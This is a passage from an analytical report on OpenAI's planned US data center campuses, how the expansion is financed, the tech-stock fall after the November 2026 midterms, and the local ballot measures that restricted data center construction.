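| Effingham County, Georgia | 3.2 GW | Georgia Power; OpenAI is the developer | Early development; power in phases from 2028 to 2032 |
| Pike County, Ohio | About 8 GW-IT | SB Energy, Nvidia | Early development; first 800 MW in 2028, buildout to 2032 |
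| Port Washington, Wisconsin | No figure in OpenAI's list | Oracle, Vantage | In development in January 2026 |
| Milam County, Texas | No figure in OpenAI's list | SB Energy | In development in January 2026 |
| Shackelford County, Texas | No figure in OpenAI's list | Oracle | In development in January 2026 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | No figure in OpenAI's list | Oracle | In development in January 2026 |
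| Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin | No figure in OpenAI's list | Microsoft | OpenAI's "latest AI campus with Microsoft" in January 2026 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | No separate figure in the 2025 plan | SoftBank | One of the five sites of September 2025; absent from OpenAI's January list |

The status of the Lordstown, Ohio, site is the least clear. OpenAI did not name any Ohio site in January, but Bridge Michigan still counted Lordstown among the Stargate projects in June.

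Some of the capacities are in GW-IT, which counts only the power that reaches the computing equipment and leaves out cooling and electrical losses. OpenAI calls Saline a 1 GW campus while DTE's contracts are for 1.4 GW, probably because OpenAI's figure also leaves these out. At Saline's ratio, 8 GW-IT in Pike County would need a supply of about 11 GW.

### Gigawatts secured and gigawatts running

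In April 2026 OpenAI announced that it had already "secured" more than 10 GW of capacity, passing its goal after adding more than 3 GW in 90 days. Secured capacity can include a contract for a campus that will not open until 2028. In January, OpenAI had described the same goal as an expansion to 10 GW by 2029, which readers could easily take to mean finished data centers.

Far less capacity is running than has been secured. Abilene is the only Stargate campus that OpenAI described as operating in its announcements from January to August. The site runs on Oracle's cloud, and OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 there. Friar's figure of about 1.9 GW for 2025 covered all of OpenAI's compute, including what it rented outside Stargate. Even if Stargate had supplied all of that, the program would have reached less than a fifth of 10 GW. OpenAI has presumably added capacity this year, but the secured total is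 a poor measure of how much.

The plans have since grown well past the original goal. OpenAI announced Effingham in July and Pike County in August, which together come to more than 11 GW. If neither was part of the April total, OpenAI now has plans for over 21 GW. Saline, Effingham and Pike County should all deliver their first capacity in 2028, so that year will be a good test of whether the contracts are turning into data centers.

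The Pike County project is the largest of these and has the most unresolved questions. SB Energy expects to supply the first 800 MW largely through existing power infrastructure. The remaining nine-tenths of the power will require new power plants, including gas plants, and new transmission lines. OpenAI says the project also depends on permits, environmental reviews and financing. State and federal agencies could therefore stop most of it. Local officials may have less control than usual because part of the site is federal land at a former uranium enrichment plant.

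The election matters most for sites that OpenAI has yet to choose and least for those that already have their approvals. In Texas, for example, the governor-elect has vowed to freeze data center construction. A freeze could delay new buildings in the state, but it would be unlikely to shut down the computers already running in Abilene.

### Effingham County after the election

OpenAI has not announced, canceled or delayed a US site since 3 November, as far as public reports show. The main news has been a second lawsuit over its project in Effingham County, Georgia, which residents filed on 6 November. They accuse OpenAI, the county's development authority and county officials of conspiracy and racketeering, according to WSB-TV's *OpenAI accused of racketeering, conspiracy over Georgia data center plan* (2026). Their lawyers say the defendants kept the project and the land deal secret until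 the important decisions had been made. The election probably didn't prompt the suit, because the same law firm had sued in September for some of the same residents.

The September lawsuit may be the greater of the two threats to OpenAI's timetable. Lee (2026) reported in *Citizen-led lawsuit challenges zoning for OpenAI Georgia data center* that the residents argue officials broke open meetings laws and ignored county procedures when they zoned the land. The residents want a court to declare the data center zoning invalid. If they win, OpenAI may need a new zoning vote, this time with the whole county aware that the land is for a data center.

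Some county officials have supported the project. Commissioner Jamie DeLoach said in July that he and his colleagues had asked tough questions about its environmental impact. State utility officials have also approved Georgia Power's agreement with OpenAI.

US Senator Raphael Warnock of Georgia has sided with the residents. He visited the area with a man who lives across the street from the site, complained about a lack of transparency and called for a moratorium, according to his office's *Warnock Visits Future OpenAI Data Center Site, Calls for Statewide Moratorium*. The dispute was continuing on 19 November, when the AJC published *OpenAI data center fight rages on in Savannah area* (2026). The residents sued within about six weeks of OpenAI's announcement, while the company was still working on the design. This gives them one advantage over Haushalter, who reached court after the developers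 had ordered billions of dollars of equipment.

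## How the expansion is paid for, and the market fall of 5 November

Developers order equipment years before a data center campus earns anything, and OpenAI's own income covers only part of the costs in the meantime. Shareholders, partners who borrow, and chip suppliers provide the rest, and many of them had become more cautious about AI before the midterms.

### From $1.4 trillion to $856 billion

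In November 2025, OpenAI had committed to spend roughly $1.4 trillion over eight years. Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren put this at about $175 billion a year in a January letter to Altman (Senator Warren's office, 2026). OpenAI's annualized revenue at the time was about $20 billion.

OpenAI has used smaller totals since then. In February 2026 it told investors to expect about $600 billion of compute spending by 2030. In July the projection rose to $750 billion, according to *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026). The July investor presentation that Stan described showed $856 billion for 2026 to 2030.

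Much of the apparent drop from $1.4 trillion comes from counting fewer years. The July figure of $856 billion over five years is $171 billion a year, almost the same annual rate as the $1.4 trillion plan. The February figure was about $120 billion a year if it covered the same five years. OpenAI therefore seems to have cut its plans by about a third and restored nearly all of the cut within five months. Some of the increase may come from a change in definition, because the February figure covered compute and the July figure covered computing power and infrastructure.

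A projection is also different from a signed contract. On 14 November AIStockWire, a newsletter that tracks AI contracts, counted $730.4 billion of signed OpenAI deals in *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026). Oracle has about $300 billion of this and Microsoft $250 billion. The count uses each contract's maximum value and excludes data center leases, so it is only a rough guide to what OpenAI will pay.

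No public document says whether OpenAI can cancel $688 billion of those contracts. If it can't, Friar had less choice about continuing than her interview suggested, since OpenAI would owe much of the money whether or not it wanted the machines. If it can, the company could shrink its plans quickly after a bad year, and the partners building for it would bear more of the loss.

### Revenue, shares and other companies' debt

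OpenAI expected revenue of roughly $36 billion this year and $350 billion in 2030, according to the July presentation. Its revenue would have to grow by about 77% a year for four years. Even with that growth, OpenAI forecast that its spending would exceed its income by $278 billion from 2026 to 2030.

The Information's forecasts for 2026 and 2027 account for $85 billion of this. That leaves about $193 billion for the following three years, or about $64 billion a year. The forecasts come from different reports and may not match exactly, but they suggest that OpenAI will need the most outside money when its largest campuses are due to open.

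One way to raise that money is to sell shares. OpenAI never has to repay shareholders, but each sale leaves the existing owners with a smaller part of the company. In March 2026 it raised $122 billion from Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon and about two dozen others (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*).

Partners can also borrow on OpenAI's behalf, using the promised rent on a campus to secure a loan. OpenAI gets to use the building, while the partner carries the construction debt in its own accounts. By late November 2025, partners had borrowed almost $100 billion to build data centers for OpenAI, according to a Financial Times report that Warren cited.

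Stan says this is why OpenAI's projected compute spending could rise while its projected cash burn fell from about $305 billion in May to $278 billion in July. The arrangement spreads the cost over many years but makes OpenAI dependent on its partners' credit. Anthropic relies on similar arrangements. It warned in its share prospectus that if its partners' financing became unavailable or more expensive, "contracted capacity may be delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered", according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $105b offering* (2026).

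Chip suppliers also put in money. In September 2025 Nvidia announced that it would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, and that OpenAI would buy at least 10 GW of Nvidia's systems. By early 2026 the investment had become a $30 billion share purchase, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026). OpenAI spends some of Nvidia's money on Nvidia's chips, so critics call such deals circular.

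Suppliers in other industries also finance their customers, as car makers do when they lend to buyers, and OpenAI does receive real machines. But if demand for AI fell, Nvidia would sell fewer chips at the same time as its OpenAI shares lost value. Nvidia's investment also makes its chip sales look stronger than they would if OpenAI had to raise all the money elsewhere.

### The "backstop" and who took its place

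OpenAI has no investment-grade credit rating, which rating agencies give to borrowers they consider unlikely to default. Lenders therefore want a higher interest rate or a guarantee from somebody with better credit. On 5 November 2025, exactly a year before the market fall, Friar suggested a federal guarantee because of this problem.

She said that a guarantee would "really drop the cost of the financing", according to SpaceDaily's *After criticism, OpenAI retracts government guarantee idea* (2025). Her reason was that nobody knows how long an AI data center will remain useful. A bank that lends against an office block can expect to sell the building if the borrower defaults, but five-year-old chips may be worth very little. If a lender charged 9% without a guarantee and 5% with one, the guarantee would save the borrower $400 million a year on a $10 billion loan, and taxpayers would owe the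 lender up to $10 billion if the borrower defaulted.

Friar withdrew the idea in a LinkedIn post, writing that the word "backstop" had "muddied the point". Altman wrote on 6 November that OpenAI did not have or want government guarantees for its data centers. Warren thought these denials were incomplete. On 27 October OpenAI had asked the White House science office to extend a 35% tax credit to AI data centers, and to offer grants, loans or loan guarantees to American manufacturers, including makers of grid equipment.

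Warren was right that Altman's statement did not rule out help for the whole industry, which would benefit OpenAI. But the cost to the government depends on the form of help. A tax credit costs a fixed share of whatever a company invests, while a loan guarantee costs nothing unless the borrower defaults, when it can cost the full amount of the loan.

In 2026 Nvidia took on much of the role that Friar had suggested for the government. In July the Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia was in talks to guarantee $250 billion of financing for OpenAI's campus in Pike County, Ohio. Nvidia's shares fell 5%. *Nvidia OpenAI backstop halved as 13F reveals its stakes* (Dina, 2026) reports that the planned guarantee was below $120 billion by mid-August, and that the Journal attributed the reduction to investors' worries about Nvidia's own risk.

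*NVIDIA Backs OpenAI’s Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal* (Lilly, 2026) reported that the final deal covers a first phase of 4.25 GW, about half of the campus, and that Nvidia is also investing $1.5 billion in the developer, SB Energy. Nvidia will decide about the other half later. The whole project will cost more than $500 billion including chips, so OpenAI still needs someone to guarantee a very large sum. Nvidia's shareholders had objected to the first plan because they would have borne the loss if OpenAI could not pay, which is much the same objection that critics make to a federal guarantee.

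### What a year's delay costs

A delay costs money because interest builds up on everything the developer has already spent, while no tenant is paying rent. As an illustration, suppose a developer borrows the full $10 billion cost of building a campus, and the tenant then borrows the full $25 billion cost of its chips, both at 8% a year. The ratio of chip to construction costs is about the same as at Saline Township.

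| When a one-year delay begins | Spent so far | Extra interest |
|---|---|---|
| Before the zoning vote | $0.2 billion | $16 million |
| With the campus half finished | $5 billion | $400 million |
| With the buildings finished but no power | $10 billion | $800 million |
| With the chips installed but no power | $35 billion | $2.8 billion |

Interest on the half-finished campus comes to about $1.1 million a day. If the developer can't pay and the bank adds the first year's interest to the loan, the second year's interest is $432 million. If the loan comes up for renewal and the bank charges 10%, a year's interest is $500 million or more. Idle chips are worse because they also go out of date. Chips that last five years lose an average of $5 billion in value each year, which is more than the interest on the entire project.

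Local bans mostly stop projects before the zoning vote, so they add little interest, though the developer loses the site and the time spent on it. The expensive delays come later, from a missing power line, a court order or a lender that pulls out. The election could therefore raise OpenAI's costs more by making lenders nervous about all new campuses than by blocking a few of them.

SB Energy, not OpenAI, would pay this interest in Pike County, but a developer that expects delays will ask for a higher rent on its next campus.

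### The fall on 5 November

Investors reacted to the election mainly by selling shares in companies that supply or build data centers. The Nasdaq Composite, an index of more than 3,000 companies weighted heavily toward technology, fell 5.5% on Thursday 5 November, its worst day since April 2025. The Nasdaq 100, which tracks the largest of them, fell 6.4% and lost $2.5 trillion in value, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026). Nvidia dropped 9% and its rival AMD 17%.

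Other reports applied the same figure to larger groups of stocks. CNN attributed the $2.5 trillion loss to the Nasdaq Composite, in KSL's *Massive tech sell-off wipes $2.5 trillion from the stock market*, and Reuters attributed it the next day to the US stock market as a whole. These can't all be exact. The Composite includes the Nasdaq 100 companies and many others, and the whole market includes still more, so the loss should be bigger for each larger group unless the additional shares rose. CNN reported that all eleven sectors of the S&P 500, a broader index of large companies, closed lower. The $2.5 trillion figure fits the Nasdaq 100 best, and the market as a whole probably lost more.

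Fortune put the loss at $3 trillion that afternoon, before trading ended. Oreskovic (2026), in *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*, gave this as the Nasdaq's midday loss, while Gioino (2026), in *Wall Street’s best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day*, gave it as the loss for all US stocks. Gioino found four of the eleven sectors still up, and the time of day explains this difference between the reports too.

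Most shares rose on Wednesday, the day between the vote and the large fall. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, gained 3%, its best day after a midterm election in 44 years. The price of oil had fallen by over 8%, and some investors apparently expected less erratic policy once the two parties shared power. Some also bought shares in Amazon, Meta and Google, reasoning that companies prevented from building data centers would keep more cash.

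But the companies most exposed to a building slowdown were already falling. On Wednesday Vistra, a power producer, lost 14%, and Vertiv, which makes power and cooling equipment for data centers, lost 13%. Asian markets fell overnight, with South Korea's main index down 5.3%. By Thursday investors no longer believed that restrictions would help the hyperscalers, and nearly everything connected with AI fell. Many investors cited the Texas governor-elect's promise to temporarily halt data center construction.

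### Other causes of the fall

The order of events is good evidence that the election mattered. Vistra and Vertiv fell on a day when the market rose, and both stood to lose business if towns and states blocked construction. UBS, a bank, estimated that potential construction pauses put around 30% of the US data center capacity expected in 2028 at risk, though it did not necessarily expect all of that capacity to be lost. Saline, Effingham and Pike County should start to open that same year.

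Analysts named several other causes. Interest rates had risen since late summer, which hurt companies that build with borrowed money. Investors doubted that the enormous sums going into AI would earn a good return. The chipmaker Qualcomm had missed its sales forecasts on Wednesday. Many of the falling shares had also risen a great deal before the drop.

The timing of the wider decline supports these explanations. The Nasdaq Composite reached a record on 6 October and closed nearly 12% lower on Thursday 5 November. It fell 5.5% that Thursday, so it was already about 7% below its peak the day before, even after Wednesday's rise. The election made the existing decline much steeper.

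CoreWeave had an even worse month. It is a neocloud, a smaller company that rents out AI chips and usually borrows heavily to buy them, and OpenAI is one of its customers. Its shares had lost at least half their value since 6 October, but they fell only about 18% in the two days after the election, so most of the decline came before the vote.

CoreWeave's debt was also under strain. Investors can insure a company's debt against default by buying a credit default swap. On 5 November the annual price of this insurance for CoreWeave reached a record of nearly 12.7% of the amount insured. The price for Intel, also a record, was 1.5%. A company in CoreWeave's position can have plenty of customers and still be unable to borrow at a rate it can afford.

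Ed Yardeni, who runs an investment research firm, did not think the fall was bad for the industry. He told CNN that the AI buildout had been "too frenzied and speculative" and that a gradual slowdown was better than a crash. His argument is reasonable for hyperscalers with large profits from other businesses, but it applies less well to OpenAI, which needs investors to keep funding it for several years.

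### Prices up to 4 December

AI shares recovered part of their losses in late November. The Nasdaq Composite rose 1.3% to 24,800 on 1 December, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026). The S&P 500 closed at 7,401 the next day, still 3.7% below its 4 November close, based on figures from Gioino and from Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026).

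On Friday 4 December, the Nasdaq Composite fell 586 points. Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Drops 586 Points as Tech Stocks Sink* linked the drop to news of OpenAI's revenue shortfall. Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, had faced hostile questions in the Senate the day before, lost 7.8% and AMD lost 8%, according to The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble* (2026). The fall in AI shares erased the whole market's gain for the week, according to Newsday's *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026).

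A rough calculation from these percentages puts the Nasdaq at about 24,100 at the end of that Friday, near its level at the close on 5 November. The December fall came mostly from investors' worry that OpenAI might not sell enough, and had little to do with permits or politics. Investors had the same worry in October, when OpenAI's run rate turned out to be lower than reported.

Borrowing became more expensive over the same month. The yield on ten-year US government bonds, which influences the interest on most long-term loans, fell to 4.84% on 5 November as investors bought safer assets. By 2 December it was 5.08%, and traders expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates the following week. A rise of 0.24 percentage points would add $24 million a year to the interest on a $10 billion loan, excluding any extra interest a bank charged for the risk of AI projects.

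### OpenAI's fundraising and Anthropic's listing

Friar's denial on 6 November that OpenAI had scaled back its fundraising is hard to reconcile with press reports. In September OpenAI was seeking $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion or more, according to a Financial Times report summarized in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026). Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* that by 31 October the target was about $20 billion, because some investors had reduced their commitments. The election can't have caused the cut, which came at least three days before it.

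Investors sent OpenAI the first $11 billion on the day of Friar's interview, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. They had probably agreed to invest before the market fell, but they did not pull out. On 12 November CNBC reported a total of $15 billion, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). The Financial Times still reported about $11 billion on 1 December. CNBC's figure may have included money that investors had promised but not yet paid.

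OpenAI has since given investors more time to join. One financial adviser told the Financial Times that no wealthy client had shown interest and that there had been "lots of arm twisting" of existing shareholders. OpenAI has also moved its planned share listing to the first half of 2027.

The missing $9 billion isn't an emergency, because OpenAI reportedly has $130 billion on its balance sheet and, at this year's rate, burns $9 billion in less than three months. The lower valuation has also done little harm. To raise $20 billion, OpenAI has to sell about 1.6% of the company at $1.25 trillion, compared with 1.4% at $1.4 trillion. Friar should worry more that investors hesitated over $20 billion, because OpenAI may need almost ten times as much from 2028 to 2030.

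Anthropic's experience suggests that investors had money for AI but were selective about where to put it. The company was preparing its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, when the market fell. Reuters reported at the time that prospective investors doubted Anthropic could begin presenting the offering the following week and wanted a valuation below the $1.5 trillion under discussion.

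Anthropic went ahead with its IPO on 18 November. It sold 980 million shares instead of the planned 825 million, at $83 each, above its price range of $70 to $78. According to AsiaOne, the sale raised $81.31 billion, the most of any IPO, and Anthropic sold another $26 billion of shares privately. The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) reported that the shares closed their first day at $97.17, up 17%, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion.

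The fall may still have lowered Anthropic's valuation, since the Financial Times said that investors had first expected $2 trillion. But it didn't delay the listing or reduce its size. Anthropic raised over $100 billion within two weeks of the worst day for technology shares in more than a year, while OpenAI could not fill a round a fifth as large.

This is partly because Anthropic's operating loss in the third quarter was $567 million, a small fraction of its revenue, while OpenAI's loss exceeded its revenue. Listed shares are also easier to sell, which is one reason an OpenAI listing could attract investors who stayed out of this round.

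### Whether other companies slowed down

Google announced on 5 November, the day of the market fall, that it would spend $17 billion on its first data center in Wyoming. Planning for a project of that size must have begun before the election, so the announcement is weak evidence about how the result changed Google's thinking. It does show that Google was willing to go ahead publicly two days after the vote.

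Meta's president, Dina Powell McCormick, was more cautious at a conference on 4 November. She said building in the United States was "going to be harder" and that every hyperscaler was now considering sites abroad, Oreskovic reported. Companies could keep their total spending the same but spend less of it in the United States. OpenAI could benefit as a customer, because it can rent computing capacity abroad, but American towns and builders would lose the work.

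Dan Ives, the analyst who expects a tenth of planned US data centers to disappear, also thinks that up to 20% could take much longer to get through regulation. He still forecasts that the large technology companies will invest more than $1 trillion in 2027, but he now expects the growth of that spending to peak that year instead of in 2028 or 2029. Spending can keep rising after its growth peaks. For example, it could grow 20% from $1 trillion to $1.2 trillion, and then 10% to $1.32 trillion.

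Companies that depend on borrowing may have to slow down sooner. Around the time of the market fall, Bloomberg reported that Microsoft was tightening its oversight of some projects by Nebius, IREN and Nscale, three smaller firms that build capacity for it. SpaceX, however, was apparently still planning a data center in Texas, where the incoming governor wants a halt. Shares in Bloom Energy, which makes fuel cells, rose 18% on 1 December after reports that SpaceX planned to use Bloom's products to power the site.

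Nvidia reported on 17 November that its quarterly revenue doubled from a year earlier to $115.8 billion, about 93% of it from data centers, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*. The quarter ended before the election, so these sales do not reflect customers' response to it. Nvidia's forecasts are a better guide because they include orders that customers expect to receive after the vote. Even the forecasts may change slowly, since a company with a half-finished campus still needs chips for it.

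## What voters decided in local data center ballots

On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers, and the side that wanted limits won 40 of them. The investors who sold AI shares two days later were worried that governments would halt construction. None of the 41 measures covers a place where OpenAI has announced a campus, and nine of the 40 results have no legal force. The other 31 restrict what developers can build, and residents aimed two of them at projects linked to Amazon, one of OpenAI's suppliers.

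### The 41 measures by type

*Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) sorts the results for Ballotpedia, a website that tracks American elections. The last column below shows what each result means for a developer.

| Type of measure | Number | Result | Effect on a developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ban | 5 | Approved | Cannot build a data center |
| Partial ban | 12 | Approved | Cannot build above a size limit, or can build only under a narrow exception |
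| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Approved | Has to wait, and may face new rules afterward |
| Zoning rules | 2 | Approved | Needs land zoned for a suitable use |
| Voter approval | 2 | Approved | Has to win a local vote for a large project |
| Financial guarantee | 1 | Approved | Has to post a guarantee to get certain tax breaks |
| Advisory vote against data centers | 2 | Approved | None in law |
| Advisory vote for data centers | 7 | Defeated | None in law |
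| Rezoning | 4 | Defeated | Cannot build on land that stays residential |
| Land-use permission | 1 | Defeated | Cannot build in an area that the city might have opened |
| Terms for talks with a developer | 1 | Defeated | Loses the agreed basis for negotiation |
| Extra reviews (Harwood, North Dakota) | 1 | Defeated | Faces no new reviews |

Of the 40 restrictive results, 31 have legal effect and nine are advisory. In six of the 31, voters refused permission, which leaves the existing rules in place. The other 25 create new rules, and 20 of those are bans or moratoriums. The three moratoriums, all in Maine, will lapse after six months unless the towns extend them.

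Voters approved 27 limits on data centers and rejected 13 measures that favored them, according to *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), a tracker from the polling firm Redbud Consulting that lets readers group measures by what a yes vote would do. Voters were evidently responding to the subject, not just voting no as they sometimes do when they dislike or don't understand a ballot question.

### Grove City's limits

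Grove City, Ohio, now requires voter approval for any development that uses more than 50 acres, 20 MW of electricity or 500,000 gallons of water a day. A 15 MW data center on ten acres would probably not need a vote. OpenAI's site in Saline Township, Michigan, covers 250 acres and has power contracts for 1.4 GW, which is five times Grove City's land limit and 70 times its power limit. Any campus of the kind OpenAI has been announcing would need voter approval in Grove City.

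In most places, a developer has to persuade a small board. In Grove City, the developer must also run a public campaign and wait for an election, in which residents can vote no without giving a reason. Lenders will probably wait for the result, so the developer will have to pay for design work and land options itself and will lose that money if voters reject the project. The measure also sets enforceable standards for a project's impact on the community, so the city keeps some control even after voters approve a project.

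The voter-approval rule in Janesville, Wisconsin, is narrower, applying only to projects that would cost more than $450 million at a single industrial site. Data centers on OpenAI's scale cost far more. The buildings at Saline alone cost $16 billion.

In Perry, a village in northeastern Ohio, more than 87% of voters backed a different approach, under which hyperscale developers must provide a financial guarantee only if they want certain tax breaks. The Highland County Press' *Data centers go 0-for-21 in ballot initiatives around Ohio* compares the guarantee to an insurance policy on the tax revenue a developer promises.

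Perry's rule is the only one of the 25 that mainly sets a financial condition, which counts against Gioino's view that voters made construction more expensive without stopping it. A developer can offer more money to a town that wants a guarantee, but in a town with a ban, the developer must first get the ban repealed. If residents have written the ban into the city charter, the city's basic law, the council cannot remove it without another public vote.

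### Counting Ohio's bans

Ohio held 21 of the 41 votes, and published accounts differ on how strict its bans are. Bonatesta counts three full bans and eight partial ones. Newsweek's *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists five cities with full bans (Granville, Hubbard, Urbana, Upper Sandusky and Piqua) and four that banned data centers above 25 MW (Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury).

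Trapnell's list leaves out Pataskala and Trenton, where voters also banned large data centers, according to *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums* (Rogelberg, 2026). Adding them brings the total to eleven, which matches Ballotpedia's count of five full bans and six partial ones. Newsweek therefore seems to have described as outright two bans that Ballotpedia considers partial.

Those two bans probably have a 25 MW limit as well. The Highland County Press reports that nine Ohio communities modeled their measures on a proposed state constitutional amendment that has this limit. If all nine kept it, only two of the eleven bans would be full bans. Ballotpedia counts three, so one community may have adopted stricter wording.

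The distinction between large and small data centers matters to a hospital or bank that wants a small one, but hardly to OpenAI. Large data centers typically draw around 100 MW, according to *A proposed constitutional amendment banning large scale data centers statewide*, a report by the Ohio public broadcaster WOUB. *Data center ban won't be on fall ballot* (Henry, 2026) reports that a 25 MW limit would prevent most modern data centers. OpenAI's planned campus in Pike County, Ohio, is due to open with 800 MW, 32 times the limit.

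### How residents got the measures onto the ballot

More than half of the measures began as citizen initiatives, according to *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026). Initiatives usually require a certain number of signatures, and residents of Trenton, a small city in southwestern Ohio, had to fight over how many they needed.

Voters in Trenton, Ohio, passed a ban on data centers above 25 MW in November by 80% to 20%, after a dispute over whether it had enough signatures to go on the ballot. The city's charter requires signatures from 10% of its "electors", and residents collected 336 valid ones. The residents argued that electors were the 1,277 people who had voted in the last general election, so they needed 128 signatures. The city council argued that electors were all 8,197 registered voters, so they needed 820. The Ohio Supreme Court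 unanimously agreed with the residents (WYSU, *Data center ban in southwest Ohio city must go before voters*, 2026), and the council put the ban on the ballot just before the deadline.

Signatures from about 4% of registered voters were enough to start the process, and the result shows that their position had broader support in the city. Organizers hope the ban will keep out an 18-building Amazon data center. It probably won't affect a four-building Amazon campus already under construction nearby, according to Rogelberg.

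Wilmington, Ohio, rezoned four pieces of residential land for a $6 billion data center. Residents needed 1,122 valid signatures to challenge the rezoning and filed 1,529, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. About 80% of voters then rejected each of the four rezonings. A developer can therefore win a council vote and lose the site if residents have the right to a referendum and use it in time.

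Other petitions never reached a vote. In Joplin, Missouri, opponents collected about 2,800 of the roughly 5,000 signatures they needed. A judge in Independence, Missouri, ruled that residents could not hold a referendum on tax incentives for a data center. In Mason, Michigan, the council repealed the data center ordinance that residents were challenging. Only 23 states allow citizen-initiated ballot measures, according to MultiState, a policy consultancy.

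Votes took place mostly where the law allowed them and opponents were well organized, often because a developer had already proposed a project. Towns with no proposed data center had little reason to vote. Opponents won 40 of these 41 votes, which is strong evidence about those places but does not mean that 98% of American towns would vote the same way.

### How many people the measures cover

Many of the communities are small. Harwood has about 940 residents and Upper Sandusky fewer than 7,000. Wilmington voted on four measures, so the 41 votes took place in at most 38 communities. If those communities averaged 50,000 residents, several times Trenton's population, they would have 1.9 million people, or about 0.6% of the US population. The real number is probably lower.

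Mahoney reports that 77% of voters across the measures rejected data center development. Few of the contests were close. The overall figure depends on whether it adds up all the votes, which gives large cities more weight, or takes the median result, which counts a village the same as a city.

Local councils have restricted far more land than voters did in November. Ohio had 125 local moratoriums before the election, and its voters added eleven bans, some possibly in places that already had a moratorium. The ballot bans should last longer, because a moratorium is temporary and a council can end one by itself.

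A local ban may also fail to cover the project that prompted it. In June, Smartland Energy proposed a 150 MW gas plant just outside Upper Sandusky that would sell power to a data center next door. A city's ban normally applies only within city limits, so it may not cover the data center site unless the city annexes it.

### OpenAI's sites and suppliers

OpenAI's announced sites are in Texas, Michigan, Georgia, Ohio, Wisconsin and New Mexico. Of these states, only Ohio and Wisconsin held local votes on data centers on 3 November. The Ohio votes did not include Pike County or Lordstown, and Wisconsin's only vote was in Janesville, where OpenAI has not announced a site.

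Vantage, a data center developer, is building a campus for Oracle and OpenAI in Port Washington, Wisconsin. On 7 April, residents voted 2,710 to 1,371 to require voter approval before the city can create a tax incremental district worth $10 million or more, or one with project costs above $10 million. In such a district, the city pays for roads and pipes and recovers the money from the extra property tax that the development brings in.

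The Port Washington measure restricts future projects but not the existing one, as Katzenberger (2026) reported in *Wisconsin city passes nation’s first anti-data-center referendum*. OpenAI's partners could have trouble expanding if they needed a new tax district. Voters there already knew what hosting one of these projects involved, so the result is fairly good evidence that a campus does not automatically gain local support, though construction was still at an early stage.

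OpenAI is more exposed through the companies it rents capacity from. Besides the ban in Trenton, there was one in Sunbury, near Columbus, which residents aimed at a possible Amazon project. That project's future is now unclear. If Amazon has to build elsewhere, its customers may wait longer for capacity or pay more for it, but losing two projects in Ohio would have little effect on what OpenAI pays.

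Even a vote against a specific project may not stop it. Rogelberg wrote that voters in Ashville, Ohio, had chosen to completely block a campus already under construction. According to Ballotpedia, however, the question was whether to uphold a summary of terms for the village's negotiations with the developer, EdgeConneX. Rejecting the terms weakens the company's position but does not order builders to stop.

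### Harwood, Clarksville and the votes still to come

Harwood's measure would have required an independent technical review, at least one public hearing and written findings before the city approved a large project, but it would not have banned anything. Residents rejected it by 325 votes to 105 (Greenwood, 2026, *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*).

Harwood's city council had already rezoned 320 acres in September 2025 for a data center by Applied Digital, a Texas company, and the measure would not have affected that project. Mayor Blake Hankey opposed the measure but disputes that the result was only a verdict on data centers. The measure's supporters blame the result on a campaign against it, according to Minot Daily News' *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (2026). Neither side's account suggests that voters wanted more data centers.

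Clarksville, Arkansas, is a better example of a town voting in a developer's favor. On 1 December its voters approved up to $55 billion in bonds for Serverfarm's data center, which is already under construction (Platt, 2026, *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*). With bonds of this type, a local government borrows in its own name and the company normally covers the repayments through its lease. Of the total, $50 billion is for equipment and improvements and $5 billion is for land. These amounts are upper limits, which helps explain why the total is so much higher than the project's $6.6 billion price.

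Opponents had forced the vote by collecting 425 signatures against each of the two bond ordinances. But *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026) notes that residents were not voting directly on whether Serverfarm could build. The ordinances also authorized agreements for the company to pay the city in place of ordinary taxes. Some residents who disliked the project may have voted yes because they expected it to go ahead and wanted the payments.

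By McCauley's count, voters favored limits in 46 of the 47 measures decided in 2026 up to 13 November. Neither of Clarksville's two results favored limits, which brings the total to 46 of 49. Hollis, Maine, votes on a 180-day moratorium on 8 December, and Mandan, North Dakota, votes on a ban on 15 December.

The proposed Mandan ban covers data centers that would draw 25 MW or more, alone or combined, so a developer couldn't avoid it by dividing a campus into smaller parts. More than 700 residents signed the petition after Stark Power proposed a $3.4 billion project, according to Bismarck Source's *Mandan Voters Decide on Proposed Data Center Ban* (2026). Stark Power has not started construction and still needs city approval, so it probably has no vested right that would protect it from a ban.

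### What residents object to

In Trenton, residents complained about noise, water use and damage to the environment. Barry Blankenship, who lives half a mile from the planned Amazon site, told WYSU that he wanted a ban because of the location. Angela Huffman, a farmer near Upper Sandusky who leads the watchdog group Farm Action, was concerned about losing farmland. People in Harwood had worried about traffic, air quality and the town's "small-town" character.

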